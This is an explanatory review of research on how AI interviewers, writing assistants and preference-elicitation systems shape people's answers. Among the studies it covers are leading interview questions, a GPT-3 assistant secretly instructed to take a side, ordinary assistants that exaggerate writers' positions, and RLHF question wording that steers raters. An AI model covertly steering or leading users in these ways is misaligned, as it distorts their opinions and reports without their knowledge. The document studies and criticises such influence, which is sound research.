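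The AI did better at restating answers, but it could still change them. In an exchange that Wuttke and colleagues use as an illustration, a respondent says a good thing about democracy is that it is "less corrupt than other countries, like the recent election in Russia". The AI replies, "You appreciate the less corrupt system in Western democracies", adds a contrast with less transparent elections elsewhere, and asks its next question. The respondent hadn't mentioned transparency. The restatement is tidier than her answer and probably close to what she meant, but the AI doesn't ask whether it is right, so she would have to interrupt to correct it.

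*AInterviewer* (Gårdhus, Vitsakis and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform for AI-led research interviews. One component checks whether the respondent has already touched on a planned question, and another can then rewrite the question around her earlier answer. The paper's example begins, "You said that you mainly use AI to help with writing tasks", and then asks which tasks. This saves the respondent from repeating herself, but if the platform has misread her earlier answer, the new question presents the error as fact. Researchers can turn off the rewriting and have the main questions asked word for word, which also makes interviews easier to compare.

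### More questions in the same time

In *Can AI interview?*, Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues (2026) tested an early version of this system as part of a larger comparison. They randomly assigned university students to a text-chat interview with either an AI or a trained but non-expert human. The interviews covered when the students had and hadn't asked for help with their studies. The researchers analysed 41 interviews, after discarding four from the first day because the AI had malfunctioned. The AI ran on OpenHermes 2.5, a small open model far less capable than current commercial ones.

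The median interview lasted about 28 or 29 minutes in both groups, but the AI asked 31 questions on average and the humans asked 14. The AI took about 3 seconds to produce a question, and the humans took 39. Students wrote 65% more text in total for the AI, though their individual answers tended to be shorter. Raters judged nearly all the answers in both groups to be on topic. They scored the human interviews slightly higher for specific detail, 3.8 compared with 3.6 out of 5, but the sample was too small to tell whether the difference was real.

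The AI and human interviewers had instructions to avoid leading questions and judgments, but Guven and colleagues didn't count how often they broke those instructions. If the same share of the AI's and the humans' questions were leading, a student talking to the AI would have been asked roughly twice as many leading questions. Follow-up questions are a particular risk because the interviewer writes them on the spot. In a sample conversation that illustrates the chat window, someone says he thinks he was about 20 when he first thought about the green transition. The interviewer then asks what "specific event or experience at the age of 20" led him to it, treating his guess as a fact and assuming that there was an event.

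Students could skip a question by clicking a button in the chat window. Five of the 20 students who talked to the AI did so, 22 times in all, and none of the 21 who talked to a human did. Guven and colleagues suggest that refusing a machine may feel less rude, that students may have treated the AI interview more like a survey, or that the AI's follow-up questions became repetitive. If the first explanation is right, people may also find it easier to tell an AI that they have no opinion, as long as it gives them that option. That would be an advantage over human interviewers, who often get opinions from people who have none.

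### How researchers score leading questions

To measure how often an interviewer asks leading questions, Anugraha, Padmakumar and Yang (2026), in *SparkMe*, count a question as leading if it introduces new content, takes something for granted, or implicitly evaluates an answer. This definition is broader than the usual one because it includes praise. They took their scoring scale from research on "clean" questioning, a style of interviewing that keeps the interviewer's own ideas and metaphors out of the questions. A language model graded each question from 1 to 5 for cleanness. The researchers then merged the three highest grades, whose criteria were very similar, which left a scale from 1 to 3.

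The questions came from interviews with 70 people in seven professions about how they use AI at work. Half the participants talked to SparkMe, the system Anugraha and colleagues had built, and half to an existing one called MimiTalk. SparkMe's questions scored 2.958 out of 3 on average and MimiTalk's scored 2.973. Any question below the top grade scored at least one point less, so at most about 4% of SparkMe's questions and 3% of MimiTalk's fell below it. Only two questions from SparkMe and three from MimiTalk got the lowest grade, which is less than 1% of each system's questions even if each interview had only ten.

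One of SparkMe's two lowest-scoring questions called it interesting that writing prompts had become an important skill for the participant, then asked how this skill "has changed the way you work with AI". The question assumes a change, but the participant could easily have said that little had changed, and Anugraha and colleagues consider the guidance mild. One of MimiTalk's lowest-scoring questions asked why the participant felt that none of their tasks were suitable for automation. This is an ordinary follow-up question if the participant had just said so, but it may be leading if they had not.

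Leading questions may be a bigger problem for AI interviewers than the automated grader's results suggest, because human readers gave lower scores. Anugraha and colleagues asked five experts in qualitative or human-centred research to read 20 of the transcripts without knowing which system had produced them. The experts rated, among other things, how well the questions avoided imposing the interviewer's assumptions and framing. On this measure, SparkMe averaged 3.75 out of 5 and MimiTalk 4.20, both below the near-perfect automated scores. The difference between the systems could be due to chance, and the experts agreed with one another only moderately.

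The experts' comments are consistent with this. They described SparkMe's questions as sometimes wordy, in several parts or heavily framed, and MimiTalk's as shorter and more neutral. But they rated SparkMe higher for following up on what people said (4.00 versus 2.95) and for drawing out detail (3.85 versus 2.70). These results may be connected, because an interviewer has to interpret an answer to follow up on it, and that interpretation becomes part of the next question. An interviewer who reads from a fixed list of questions avoids this but learns less.

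SparkMe's design also shows how an AI interviewer can come to ask leading questions without anyone intending it. Every few turns, the system simulates several ways the conversation could continue, including the participant's answers, and favors the line of questioning with the highest predicted score. The score rises for covering planned topics and finding new ones, and falls for asking many questions. It includes no penalty for leading questions, although Anugraha and colleagues note that other researchers could add further goals.

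In one SparkMe example, the participant is a language model playing someone who does legal work. SparkMe first simulates this person saying that they use AI to "stress-test" their own assumptions. It then asks the participant to think of AI as a "stress test" for their reasoning, and asks how they "intentionally design" their conversations with it for that purpose. The participant answers that they treat AI as "a deliberate stress test". SparkMe appears to have put its own simulated answer into a question and got it back as a finding, though the phrase may have come up earlier in the conversation, and a real person might have objected to it.

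People can't be relied on to notice afterwards that an AI interviewer has led them. Participants in the 70 interviews rated the correctness of summaries of what they had talked about at 4.23 out of 5 for SparkMe and 3.46 for MimiTalk. The comparison between the systems is probably sound, since the summaries had the same format. The scores are harder to interpret, because people in the choice blindness experiments accepted many answers that weren't theirs.

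The closest thing to a measured rate of leading questions is a few per cent, for AI systems built for research interviews. That figure comes from an automated grader that is more lenient than human experts. There seems to be no comparable count for the strongest models of 2026, or for assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude when they ask people what they want. Such a count would have to judge each question in light of everything the user had already said. "How waterproof do the boots need to be?" is a leading question for a buyer who hasn't mentioned water, but a reasonable one for a buyer who has just complained about wet feet.

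A count would also not show how much the questions change people's answers, but AI interviewers make that effect easier to measure. According to Gårdhus and colleagues, their platform can run split-ballot experiments on the wording of particular questions, so a researcher could compare the original questions with versions rewritten around people's earlier answers.

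## Opinion suggestions while people write

AI systems can suggest what people write, in addition to influencing their answers through the wording of interview questions. Email programs offer smart replies, short ready-made responses that a user can send with a click. Word processors complete sentences as people type, and Codex can draft whole messages. *Who Wrote this?* (2022), which is about smart replies at work, uses "priming" for cases where the user would have replied differently without the suggestion. Researchers can measure this by comparing people who write with suggestions to people who write without them.

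### An assistant that takes a side

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, showed 1,506 Americans a mock Reddit discussion about whether social media is good for society and asked them to reply in at least five sentences. About a third wrote unaided. The others used an editor in which GPT-3, an older OpenAI model, suggested a continuation whenever they paused for three quarters of a second. The suggestion appeared in grey after their text, and they could accept it word by word with the tab key. Some of them got a model with a hidden instruction to argue that social media is good for society, and the rest got one instructed to argue that it is bad.

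When people argued firmly for the other side, the model continued their argument despite the instruction at the start, so the researchers inserted a second instruction just before the last sentence each person had written. Even then, only 62% of the suggestions that finished a half-written sentence took the intended side, compared with 86% of those that were whole sentences.

Another 500 people judged what each sentence argued. Unaided writers called social media good in 28% of their sentences and bad in 38%. People with the favourable or critical assistant were about twice as likely to argue for its view. These ratios come from a logistic regression, so they are probably odds ratios. If so, the share of favourable sentences rose from 28% to about 44%, not 56%. Averaged over whole posts, the effect size was about 0.5 (Cohen's d).

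Some of the effect came from convenience. It was largest among people who finished in under 160 seconds, and about half as large among those who took four to six minutes. But few people let the model write for them. Participants wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggestions, and took only 11.5% entirely from the model.

Afterwards, without the assistant, everyone answered a survey asking whether social media is good for society. Among unaided writers, 35% said yes, compared with 45% of those who had used the favourable assistant. The effect size was 0.22 for the favourable assistant and 0.19 for the critical one, less than half the effect on the text. The posts therefore probably exaggerated how far people's opinions had moved, which is response bias. The survey result is less likely to reflect response bias, because everyone was asked the same question and it suggested no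 answer. People may still have wanted to agree with what they had written a few minutes earlier.

After the task, the researchers also asked people what they had thought before it. They hadn't asked beforehand because stating an opinion might have committed people to it. The recalled opinions differed between the groups by 0.14 standard deviations, so some people seem to have misremembered their old opinion as closer to their new one, which would make the change hard to notice. Most people didn't notice the assistant's slant. Only 10% of those whose view it shared, and 30% of those whose view it opposed, thought its suggestions were unbalanced.

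### Warnings that did not help

Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and others published a follow-up in *Science Advances* in March 2026. Its two experiments involved 2,582 people in total (Dolan, 2026, *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*). In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in schools. Those given suggestions in favour of testing ended up nearly half a point closer to the assistant's position, on a five-point scale, than those who wrote unaided.

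About 30% of the people who got suggestions accepted none of them, and their opinions were also closer to the assistant's side. They may differ from the rest because they chose to accept nothing. But in the 2023 experiment, people who disagreed with the model accepted fewer suggestions. If that was also true here, those who accepted none probably started further from the assistant's side than average, so the comparison understates how far they moved.

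A third group read the assistant's arguments as a list before writing unaided, and their opinions moved less. So the arguments alone don't explain the whole effect, although people may have paid less attention to a list than to words appearing where they were typing.

In the second experiment, 1,097 people wrote about the death penalty, votes for people convicted of serious crimes, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The researchers had recorded their opinions weeks earlier, so they didn't have to rely on participants' memory of what they used to think. The opinions of people who wrote with a slanted assistant shifted towards its side, while those of people who wrote unaided didn't. Some participants were warned about the bias beforehand and others were told right after writing, but neither group's opinions shifted any less. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly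 shape views on social issues*, roughly three quarters of the people who had AI support called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced".

Warnings may work better when the AI system is openly arguing. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, a survey experiment on economic misconceptions, found that models persuaded people less when they were perceived as politically biased. Someone arguing with a chatbot can discount its claims as biased, which is harder to do when the words are already part of her own essay.

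Telling people that an assistant is biased also doesn't give them the arguments it left out, so the debriefing doesn't show whether people would keep these opinions if they had full information. Showing them the best case for the other side and then asking again would be more informative.

### How suggestions decide what people consider

In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) studied what happens while people write with such an assistant. They had 19 people write on the 2023 platform, again with a slanted model. Immediately afterwards, they replayed each person's session, pausing to ask what the writer had been thinking when a suggestion appeared or when they accepted one.

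The suggestions usually appeared before people had worked out what to say. "I'm not in my head thinking. I'm reading," one writer said. People then asked themselves whether they agreed with the suggestion, which is easier than thinking of a point. Many accepted anything that didn't contradict their views, sometimes because it was well written. Finally, they made it their own by rewording it or adding an example from their lives, but they usually kept its framing.

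People felt in control throughout because they could reject or change any suggestion, but they could choose only among the ideas the model offered. One man who had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media accepted several critical suggestions because "no matter how negative the suggestions were, they weren't wrong".

Suppose a woman believes four good things and four bad things about social media and is writing a post with room for four points. Alone, she would probably mention two of each. An AI assistant suggests three criticisms. She rejects one she thinks is false, accepts the other two, and adds one good point and one bad point of her own. Her post now has three criticisms and one benefit, all of which she believes. If she judges her opinion by what she has written, or by what comes to mind most easily, she will conclude that she is more critical than she thought. Zaller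 and Feldman argue that survey answers depend on which considerations come to mind, and here the language model's suggestions influence which ones do.

The researchers looked for this pattern in a larger group by analysing logs from 1,291 sessions of the 2023 experiment. They used language models to sort the suggestions and the writing into 20 topics, such as loneliness or access to news.

| What a suggestion on a topic went with | All text in the post | Only words the person typed |
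| --- | --- | --- |
| Odds of writing about the topic, after at least one suggestion | 3.97 times as high | 1.65 times as high |
| Extra words on the topic, per suggestion | 4.4 | 2.0 |

If 20% of people would otherwise mention a topic, multiplying the odds by 3.97 raises that share to about 50%. The second column matters more for the explanation because it leaves out the accepted text. People who had seen a suggestion about loneliness also wrote more about loneliness in their own words. Some were arguing against the suggestion, as two interviewees said they had, but the subject still came from the model.

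Bhat and colleagues say that their work is "not strictly causal". A model that completes sentences bases its suggestions on the text so far, so someone who has begun to write about loneliness will get suggestions about loneliness. Some of the link between suggestions and topics must therefore come from what people had already written. The researchers assigned people at random to a favourable or critical assistant, so the broad differences in topics between those groups are better evidence of the assistant's influence. It is still unclear which of the three steps changed people's opinions. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that her experiments couldn't identify the mechanism either. People might adjust their opinions to match what they wrote, infer their opinions from it, or have one side's arguments fresher in mind.

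The logs and the platform came from the 2023 experiment, and several researchers worked on all three studies. The studies therefore provide less independent evidence for this mechanism than three unrelated studies would.

### Assistants that nobody told to take a side

Companies don't usually tell a writing assistant which side to favour. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) tested ordinary mid-2025 versions of Claude, ChatGPT and DeepSeek. In the main study, 1,501 British adults rated their agreement with political proposals, listed their reasons and wrote a paragraph on each proposal. A model then wrote its own paragraph based on the rating, the reasons or the participant's paragraph, and participants could edit it until it reflected their opinion. They edited it only 23% of the time, usually slightly,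 and in 63% of cases they preferred the model's paragraph to their own.

Readers who didn't know about the AI rated the writers 4.5 points more extreme on a 100-point scale, and 7.8 points more confident, when they read the model's version. Most writers had said they didn't want to seem more extreme. In a follow-up study, warning writers that this tends to happen didn't reliably change how often they edited the paragraph or preferred it.

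Here the models had no side to promote, but they stated the writer's own position more strongly, much as the assistant did when it summed up the boot buyer's click. The distortion was largest when the model had only a number or a few bullet points to work from, which is about as much information as an answer menu collects. Röttger and colleagues measured how readers saw the writers, so this is evidence of distorted reports. They did not measure whether the writers' opinions changed.

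The distortion is also hard to remove without making the assistant less popular. Telling the model to preserve the writer's position didn't reliably help. Generating several drafts and choosing the one predicted to be closest to the writer's position cut the exaggeration by more than half. But writers then preferred the model's paragraph in 48.8% of cases, down from 58.9%, probably because the chosen drafts also sounded less confident and less clear.

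Naaman told Science News that he asks AI for help only after writing down his own thoughts. The British writers also wrote first, and most still preferred the model's version. Writing first may protect a person's ideas, but they may still send the model's account of them instead of their own.

Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2025), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, come closer to preference elicitation. They asked 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write about their favourite food, celebrity and festival, and to write an email asking their boss for leave. Some got suggestions from GPT-4o, which had no instruction to favour either culture. Indians who wrote with it named more Western things than those who wrote without it, and described their own food and festivals more as an outsider would. Although the groups were small and people's preferences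 may not have changed along with what they wrote, an ordinary model moved answers about personal taste in a consistent direction.

### From essays to clarifying questions

Suggested answers to a clarifying question could influence users less or more than these writing suggestions do. Choosing an answer takes a second, and the user doesn't have to argue for it or add her own examples. If people change their minds by elaborating on an idea, a click should have less effect, unless the assistant then asks her why she chose that answer. But the effect could also be larger, because GPT-3 tended to follow people who had already argued for a position, and a user at the start of a conversation has given the assistant almost nothing to follow. Its suggestions will then depend mostly on what the model usually produces.

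Researchers should first measure which opinions an ordinary model's suggestions favor. They could generate suggestions for the same question thousands of times and compare them with the answers people give unprompted. If 80% of the suggestions recommend waterproof boots but only 40% of hikers ask for them, researchers could then test whether the suggestions change what hikers ask for.

An experiment could ask people what they want in boots, then randomly assign them to three groups when they come to buy weeks later. One group would answer an open question with no suggestions, another would see the assistant's usual suggestions, and the third would see suggestions drawn at random from the reasons other buyers had given. The third group would help separate the effect of seeing any suggestions from the effect of the model's selection. The researchers would record what people bought and, a week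 later, give everyone the arguments on both sides and ask again in neutral words. The opinion experiments asked people once, soon after writing, about matters on which they had nothing to lose. Even for the slanted assistants, it is unknown whether the change in opinion lasts, and Jakesch and colleagues thought the change they found was probably temporary.

Such an experiment would need about 400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2, the size of the survey effect in 2023. An ordinary assistant probably has a weaker lean than one with hidden instructions, so its effect may be smaller. Detecting an effect of 0.1 would take about 1,600 people in each group.

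## Models that choose the questions and act on the answers

The people in the writing experiments could see each suggestion and delete it. In some other AI systems, a language model decides what to ask a person, and a program uses her answers to predict what she would want and choose for her. She sees the questions, but not the prediction or anything the system inferred about topics the questions didn't cover.

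### An interview in free text

In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2025) tested a method they call GATE (generative active task elicitation), in which a language model interviews a user and then predicts her judgments. The researchers write a short description of what the model has to find out, such as which online articles the user likes to read. From this description and the conversation so far, the model (GPT-4 in the main experiments) writes the question it predicts will reveal the most. The user can type any reply. After five minutes, GPT-4 receives the transcript and a new case, such as an article the interview didn't cover, and estimates the probability that she would say yes to it.

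Li and colleagues had GPT-4 question users in three ways. It asked open questions, such as what hobbies they have and why they enjoy them; it asked yes-or-no questions; or it invented examples for them to judge, such as an article about fusion cooking.

Researchers tested GATE on three tasks with 388 people, and registered their analysis in advance. Depending on the task, GPT-4 had to predict which of 16 newspaper and magazine articles a person would want to read, in which of 28 situations they would think it acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, or which of 54 strings of text they would accept as email addresses. Other participants wrote a paragraph describing their preferences instead of answering questions. In the article task, two more groups spent the allotted five minutes judging real news items from a database.

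The score was the probability GPT-4 had given to the person's actual answer. If it had put the chance of a yes at 0.8, it scored 0.8 when the person said yes and 0.2 when they said no. Li and colleagues measured how far this score rose during the interview and gave credit for rising early. By this measure, open questions beat every alternative for articles and email addresses, and did about as well as people's own paragraphs for the bread. In an earlier version of the paper, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) reported that GATE improved on the paragraphs in seven of ten comparisons. This fell to six of ten if only the final score counted, so part of GATE's advantage came from raising the score earlier.

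The interviews probably helped because people leave things out when they describe what they want. One participant wrote that an email address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", then accepted one ending in ".edu". People who wrote a paragraph about their taste in articles rated how well it covered their preferences at 5.3 out of 7 on average, but at 3.9 after seeing the test articles. Users also said that GATE raised points they hadn't considered, especially about the bread and the email addresses. If so, GATE may have helped them form preferences as well as report them.

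GATE lets users answer in their own words, but the researchers' description sets the subject, and GPT-4 decides which parts of it to cover in five minutes. Users couldn't ask questions back, and the instructions told them not to try. Li and colleagues had allowed free conversation in early trials, but the model repeated itself or lost track of the task.

What a user volunteers also matters only if the model acts on it. In a test with Mixtral, an openly available model, one user said early on that he loved post-apocalyptic fiction. The model kept asking about it until he asked to talk about running instead. It then asked whether he had read about running as preparation for emergencies, "either in a post-apocalyptic scenario" or in real life. He was free to say anything, but a transcript like that contains little about his other interests.

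A model can also go wrong by taking an answer too literally. One person said that an email address didn't need a full stop after the @ sign, then accepted "user@domain.edu", which has one. She meant only that the full stop was optional, or perhaps she had misread the question. When Li and colleagues reused the transcripts with the newer GPT-4o, it predicted from this answer that she would reject the address, while the older GPT-4 predicted that she would accept it. GPT-4o did worse on email addresses overall, and Li and colleagues think it was more sensitive to stray answers like this one.

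### Whether the interview changed anyone

A system scored on how well it predicts people can improve by learning more about them or by making them easier to predict. Li and colleagues cite earlier research by Krueger and others on the second possibility. It matters for GATE because participants judged the test cases after the interview. If a question had led someone to like articles about yoga, GPT-4's correct prediction of her new taste would have counted as a success.

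To check for this, they compared the people GATE had interviewed with the people who wrote paragraphs. The share who said yes to each test case was generally similar in the two groups, and the researchers concluded that the interviews had not shifted people's preferences.

This is somewhat reassuring, but the check could miss a lot. For the articles, it compared 92 people with 30, so the groups would have to differ by about 20 percentage points on any one article before chance became an unlikely explanation, and a wording effect of 10 points would be hard to detect. The shares could also stay the same if the interviews made some people more interested in a subject and others less. The people who wrote paragraphs had just spent time working out what they liked too, so the check can't detect an effect that both tasks had in common. To detect one, the researchers would have needed a group who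 judged the articles without doing either task first.

The check does make it unlikely that the questions pushed everyone strongly in one direction. Li and colleagues also mention automation bias, the tendency to give a machine's output too much weight, as a risk of interactive systems like GATE. They say more work is needed to establish whether the risk is greater with these systems than when people write their own instructions.

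### Comparisons chosen by calculation

GPT-4 has no explicit way to work out which question would be most informative. Handa, Gal and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models*, a paper that shares several researchers with the GATE study, gave that job to a statistical program. Their system, OPEN, recommends news articles and works like this:

1. GPT-4 reads a description of the subject and names ten features that might matter to a reader, such as whether an article discusses science. It also ranks them by importance.
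2. The program creates a set of imaginary readers, each with a random liking or dislike for every feature. Their feelings vary most about the features that GPT-4 ranked highly.
3. The program considers every possible comparison between two options, each with two of the ten features, and picks the one whose answer should reduce its uncertainty the most.
4. GPT-4 turns this comparison into an ordinary question and writes an example article for each option.
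5. The user picks A or B. The program gives more weight to the imaginary readers who would probably have made the same choice, draws a new set that resembles them, and returns to step 3.

Each imaginary reader has a number for every feature, and an option's score is the sum of the numbers for its features. The chance that a reader picks A over B is 1 / (1 + e^−d), where d is A's score minus B's. Suppose a reader has 0.8 for science, 0.2 for travel, 0.3 for politics and −0.3 for sport. If A combines science and travel and B combines politics and sport, A scores 1.0 and B scores 0, so d is 1 and the reader picks A 73% of the time.

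Ten features make 45 possible options and 990 comparisons between them. The program learns little from a comparison that all the imaginary readers would answer the same way, or that each would answer almost at random. It learns most when each reader has a clear answer but the readers disagree.

About 40 people tried each version of the system for five minutes, then chose between the articles in 15 pairs from *The New York Times*. OPEN's predictions improved more over the session than those of any version that relied on GPT-4 alone. The program chose more useful comparisons than GPT-4 did and made better predictions from the same answers. People did much worse when they had to interpret the program's lists of features themselves, without GPT-4's wording.

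OPEN limits what the user can express much more than GATE does. GPT-4 picks ten features before the user answers any questions, and she can't add others. A reader who chooses articles by author can show this only through features that happen to go with her favourite writers. Handa and colleagues list the fixed set of features as a limitation and suggest that a later version could propose new ones when it is unsure. Because the program adds up the scores, it also can't represent a reader who likes politics and likes sport but dislikes articles that mix them.

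GPT-4's ranking also has a lasting effect. In the formula Handa and colleagues give, the starting spread of likings has a base of 1.2 and falls by 0.12 with each step down the ranking. If the ranks are numbered from zero, the last feature starts with a tenth of the first one's spread. If they are numbered from one, the last feature has no spread, so the program treats it as certain from the outset that nobody cares about that feature.

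The example articles can also cause errors. If the option "discusses science" comes with a made-up headline about Mars, a user who likes space may click on it, and the program records a liking for science. She has no way to indicate whether she chose the description or the headline.

Handa and colleagues also asked people to rank the ten features themselves. These rankings predicted people's choices worse than the numbers OPEN learned, so the researchers concluded that people's own rankings are a poor indicator of their actual preferences. The rankings did worse partly because they don't show how much each feature matters, and OPEN's predictions also got worse when the researchers reduced its numbers to a ranking. The conclusion also assumes that people's clicks show their real preferences. A reader who ranks world news first and then clicks on recipes may have misjudged herself, or she may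 be describing what she would like to read more of, so it isn't obvious that a recommender should follow her clicks.

Handa and colleagues warn that someone could use preference data to manipulate people, but they did not test whether their questions changed anyone's taste. One participant complained that the chatbot seemed to have "its own 'agenda'", but that person was using a comparison version instead of OPEN, in which GPT-4 asked open questions.

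OPEN's formula calculates the chance of each answer only from the features in the two options and how much the user likes them. It leaves out the wording, the order of the options and the appeal of the examples. If any of these pushes a user towards one option, the program attributes the effect to the user's preferences.

### A leading question that confirms itself

An invented example shows where that mistake leads. A system has to give each user either A or B. Half of users want A and half want B, and the system starts from the correct assumption that the two are equally likely. It also assumes that people's answers are right 80% of the time, whichever they want. But it asks a leading question. Of those who want A, 90% say "A", and so do 50% of those who want B. Here is what happens with 1,000 users:

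| | Say "A" | Say "B" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 500 users who want A | 450 | 50 |
| 500 users who want B | 250 | 250 |

After hearing "A", the system estimates an 80% chance that the user wants A, but only 450 of the 700 people who said "A" (64%) want it. The system gives A to 70% of users, although only 50% want it. Half of those who want B get A, whereas only a fifth would if the system's assumption were right.

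Everyone gets the option they named, so the system scores perfectly when judged by people's answers. But only 700 of the 1,000 users get the option they wanted, instead of the 800 the system predicts. Users who wanted A do better than predicted, since 90% of them get it, so all of the harm falls on those who wanted B. Some of them may not complain, because choosing something can make people like it a little more.

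More questions don't necessarily help. If the system asks a similar leading question and the user answers "A" again, its estimate that she prefers A rises to 94%. The correct probability is 76% if her two answers are independent of each other, and it stays at 64% if she is only repeating herself to be consistent.

The error grows if the system learns from its own records. Suppose 70% of users say "A" and the system assumes that answers are right 80% of the time. It then estimates that 83% of users want A, since 0.83 × 0.8 + 0.17 × 0.2 is about 0.7. This correction for mistakes moves the estimate further from the true 50%. The system now starts from 83% with every new user, so even when someone says "B", it puts the chance that she wants A at 56% and gives her A. Everyone then gets A whatever they say, although 83% of the people who say "B" actually want B.

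Choosing questions by how informative they are wouldn't prevent this. Informativeness is usually measured in bits, and one bit would completely settle an even choice between A and B. The system estimates that the question will give 0.28 bits, but it gives about 0.15. OPEN's calculation has no term for wording, so it would rate this question as highly as a neutral one about the same options.

A split-ballot experiment would expose the problem. If a random half of users got a question that leaned equally far towards B, 30% of them would say "A", compared with 70% of those asked the original question, a question effect of 40 points. The system could then replace its assumed 80% with the measured rates. It would still give A to people who said "A", since 64% is more than half, but it would have a measure of its uncertainty and a reason to ask another, differently worded question.

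### Changing the question to suit the algorithm

In the example, the system goes wrong because its assumption about answers doesn't match its question. Developers usually deal with such a mismatch by improving the assumption. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried instead to change people's answers to fit the assumption.

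Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a common way to train AI systems. People compare two examples of the system's behaviour and say which is better. A program then looks for a reward function, a formula that scores behaviour, that would explain their choices. This requires assuming some rule by which people turn what they value into a choice. The system then trains to get high scores from the reward function.

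The experiments used a game in which a delivery van moves on a grid. Each move loses one point, or two on brick roads. A coin earns one point, reaching the destination earns 50, and hitting a sheep loses 50. Participants learned these values, then compared pairs of short paths, mostly of three moves each.

Most researchers assume that people prefer the path that earned more points, a rule called partial return. Under another rule, called regret, people prefer the path that fell short of the best possible play by fewer points. Suppose a van collects a coin on one path while driving away from its destination, and on the other drives straight towards the destination without collecting a coin. The first path earns −2 points and the second −3, so partial return favours the first. But the first path leaves the van six squares further from the destination, so regret favours the second.

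Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried three ways of getting people to choose between paths by partial return or by regret. The first displayed each path's points or regret beside it, which is impossible in real use because the program hasn't yet learned the reward function. The second trained people to calculate the quantity and apply the rule. The third changed only the question. They asked the control group "Which path do you prefer?", the group meant to use partial return "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", and the group meant to use regret "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

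The table gives the share of choices that matched each rule, first in the control group and then in the group the researchers tried to influence.

| Intervention | People per group | Matched partial return | Matched regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Display the quantity | 39 to 43 | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
| Train people in the rule | 10 | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
| Train them, then switch to a new game | 10 | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
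| Change only the question | 9 | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

Wording the question around immediate outcomes raised agreement with partial return by about ten points, which is unlikely to be due to chance. Wording it around decision-making had no measurable effect on agreement with regret, perhaps because people already leaned towards regret when asked which path they preferred.

In another version of the game, tunnels carried the van to a random place. The researchers asked some people "Which path do you prefer to start with?", hoping they would consider both the points earned and where the van ended up. People's choices moved towards regret instead of moving reliably towards the rule the researchers intended.

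These experiments are small. The researchers removed 33 of the 60 people in the question experiment for misunderstanding the game or not paying attention. The statistical tests also count each of the roughly 400 choices in a group as separate evidence, although only nine people made them. One or two people who understood the new question differently could account for much of the shift.

When people's choices matched the rule more closely, the resulting reward function was usually better, but not always. After the question changed in the original game, programs trained on people's choices more often drove the van almost perfectly, under both rules. Training people to follow partial return made their choices match it much better, but the resulting programs did worse than those in the control group.

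Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that they aim to alter only how people use their underlying reward function to make choices, not the function itself. The function was almost guaranteed to stay the same in these experiments, because the researchers assigned the values, such as how much a coin was worth to a van, and excluded participants who failed a test of the rules or preferred a path that hit a sheep. Because the values were assigned, the experiments can't show what would happen to participants' own values.

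The researchers considered whether their interventions had simply taught people the point values better. They argue that one group's choices should then have fitted both rules better, but each group's choices fitted mainly the rule it had been steered towards. They still accept that some mixing of the two effects is possible. They didn't measure people's values again afterwards, which would be the direct test.

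The question experiment also has a simpler reading. Someone whose values stay exactly the same should answer "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" differently from "Which path do you prefer?" On the four-step account of survey answers, the new wording changed how people interpreted the question, and they may have answered it accurately. This isn't a distortion as long as the program accounts for which question people were answering. In the earlier example, the system treated its question as neutral when it wasn't.

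The training looks more like a deliberately induced response bias. Afterwards, people rated how often they agreed with the rule they had learned, from 1 for "always disagreed" to 7 for "always agreed". Those who had learned the regret rule averaged 6.3, and those who had learned partial return averaged 4.2. Many people in the second group therefore seem to have recorded choices they only partly agreed with. This did no harm in a game about a van, but the same method would be harder to defend if people were judging something they cared about.

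Most companies train chatbots with RLHF, in which people compare two replies without a table of points to consult. Someone who has never thought about whether she prefers a cautious answer about a medicine to a confident one may work it out while comparing them. Asking which reply "reflects better decision-making" could then affect what she comes to value, and a reward function learned from her choices would pass that effect on to every user of the chatbot. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite evidence that people who know their answers will train an AI system sometimes override their own judgment to teach it the norms they think it should have. Their own experiments don't cover chatbots, where training mostly involves single replies and the rules they compared hardly differ.

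### Guesses that fill the unasked questions

A system can't ask about every preference, so it has to guess some of them. *When to Ask a Question* (Park, Donahue and Raghavan, 2026) presents a mathematical model of how a system chooses which to ask about and which to guess. Each user has a list of yes-or-no preferences, such as whether she would like to visit each of several places in a city. There are two types of user with opposite tastes, and one type may be more common. On any given item, a user differs from her type with a fixed probability. The system knows this probability and how common each type is, but not which type a particular user is. It can ask her about some items and must guess the others. In the main version of the model, each correct guess gives her one point and each question takes one away.

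Suppose there are ten items, 90% of users are of the common type, and everyone departs from their type on one item in ten. If the system asks nothing and guesses the common tastes, it gets 8.2 items right on average, which is the best it can do. If it asks one question, it loses a point for asking, and the answer never changes its guesses, because even an unusual answer only makes the two types equally likely. Asking two questions can change the guesses, but it lowers the average score to 7.0.

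| Questions asked | Average for the common type | Average for the rare type | Average for everyone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 9.0 | 1.0 | 8.2 |
| Two | 7.1 | 6.0 | 7.0 |

So the policy that is best on average gets almost everything wrong for users with rare tastes, although two questions would have fixed most of that. Asking isn't worthwhile on average when only one user in ten benefits, even though the system has no bias against those users and its estimate of the proportions is exact.

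Park and colleagues then let the system give extra weight to users who fare badly. With a moderate weight, it often asks more questions. It may also hedge by filling some items to suit one type of user and some to suit the other. With an extreme weight on the worst-off user, it goes back to asking nothing, because in their model the burden of the questions then outweighs any benefit she could get from the answers.

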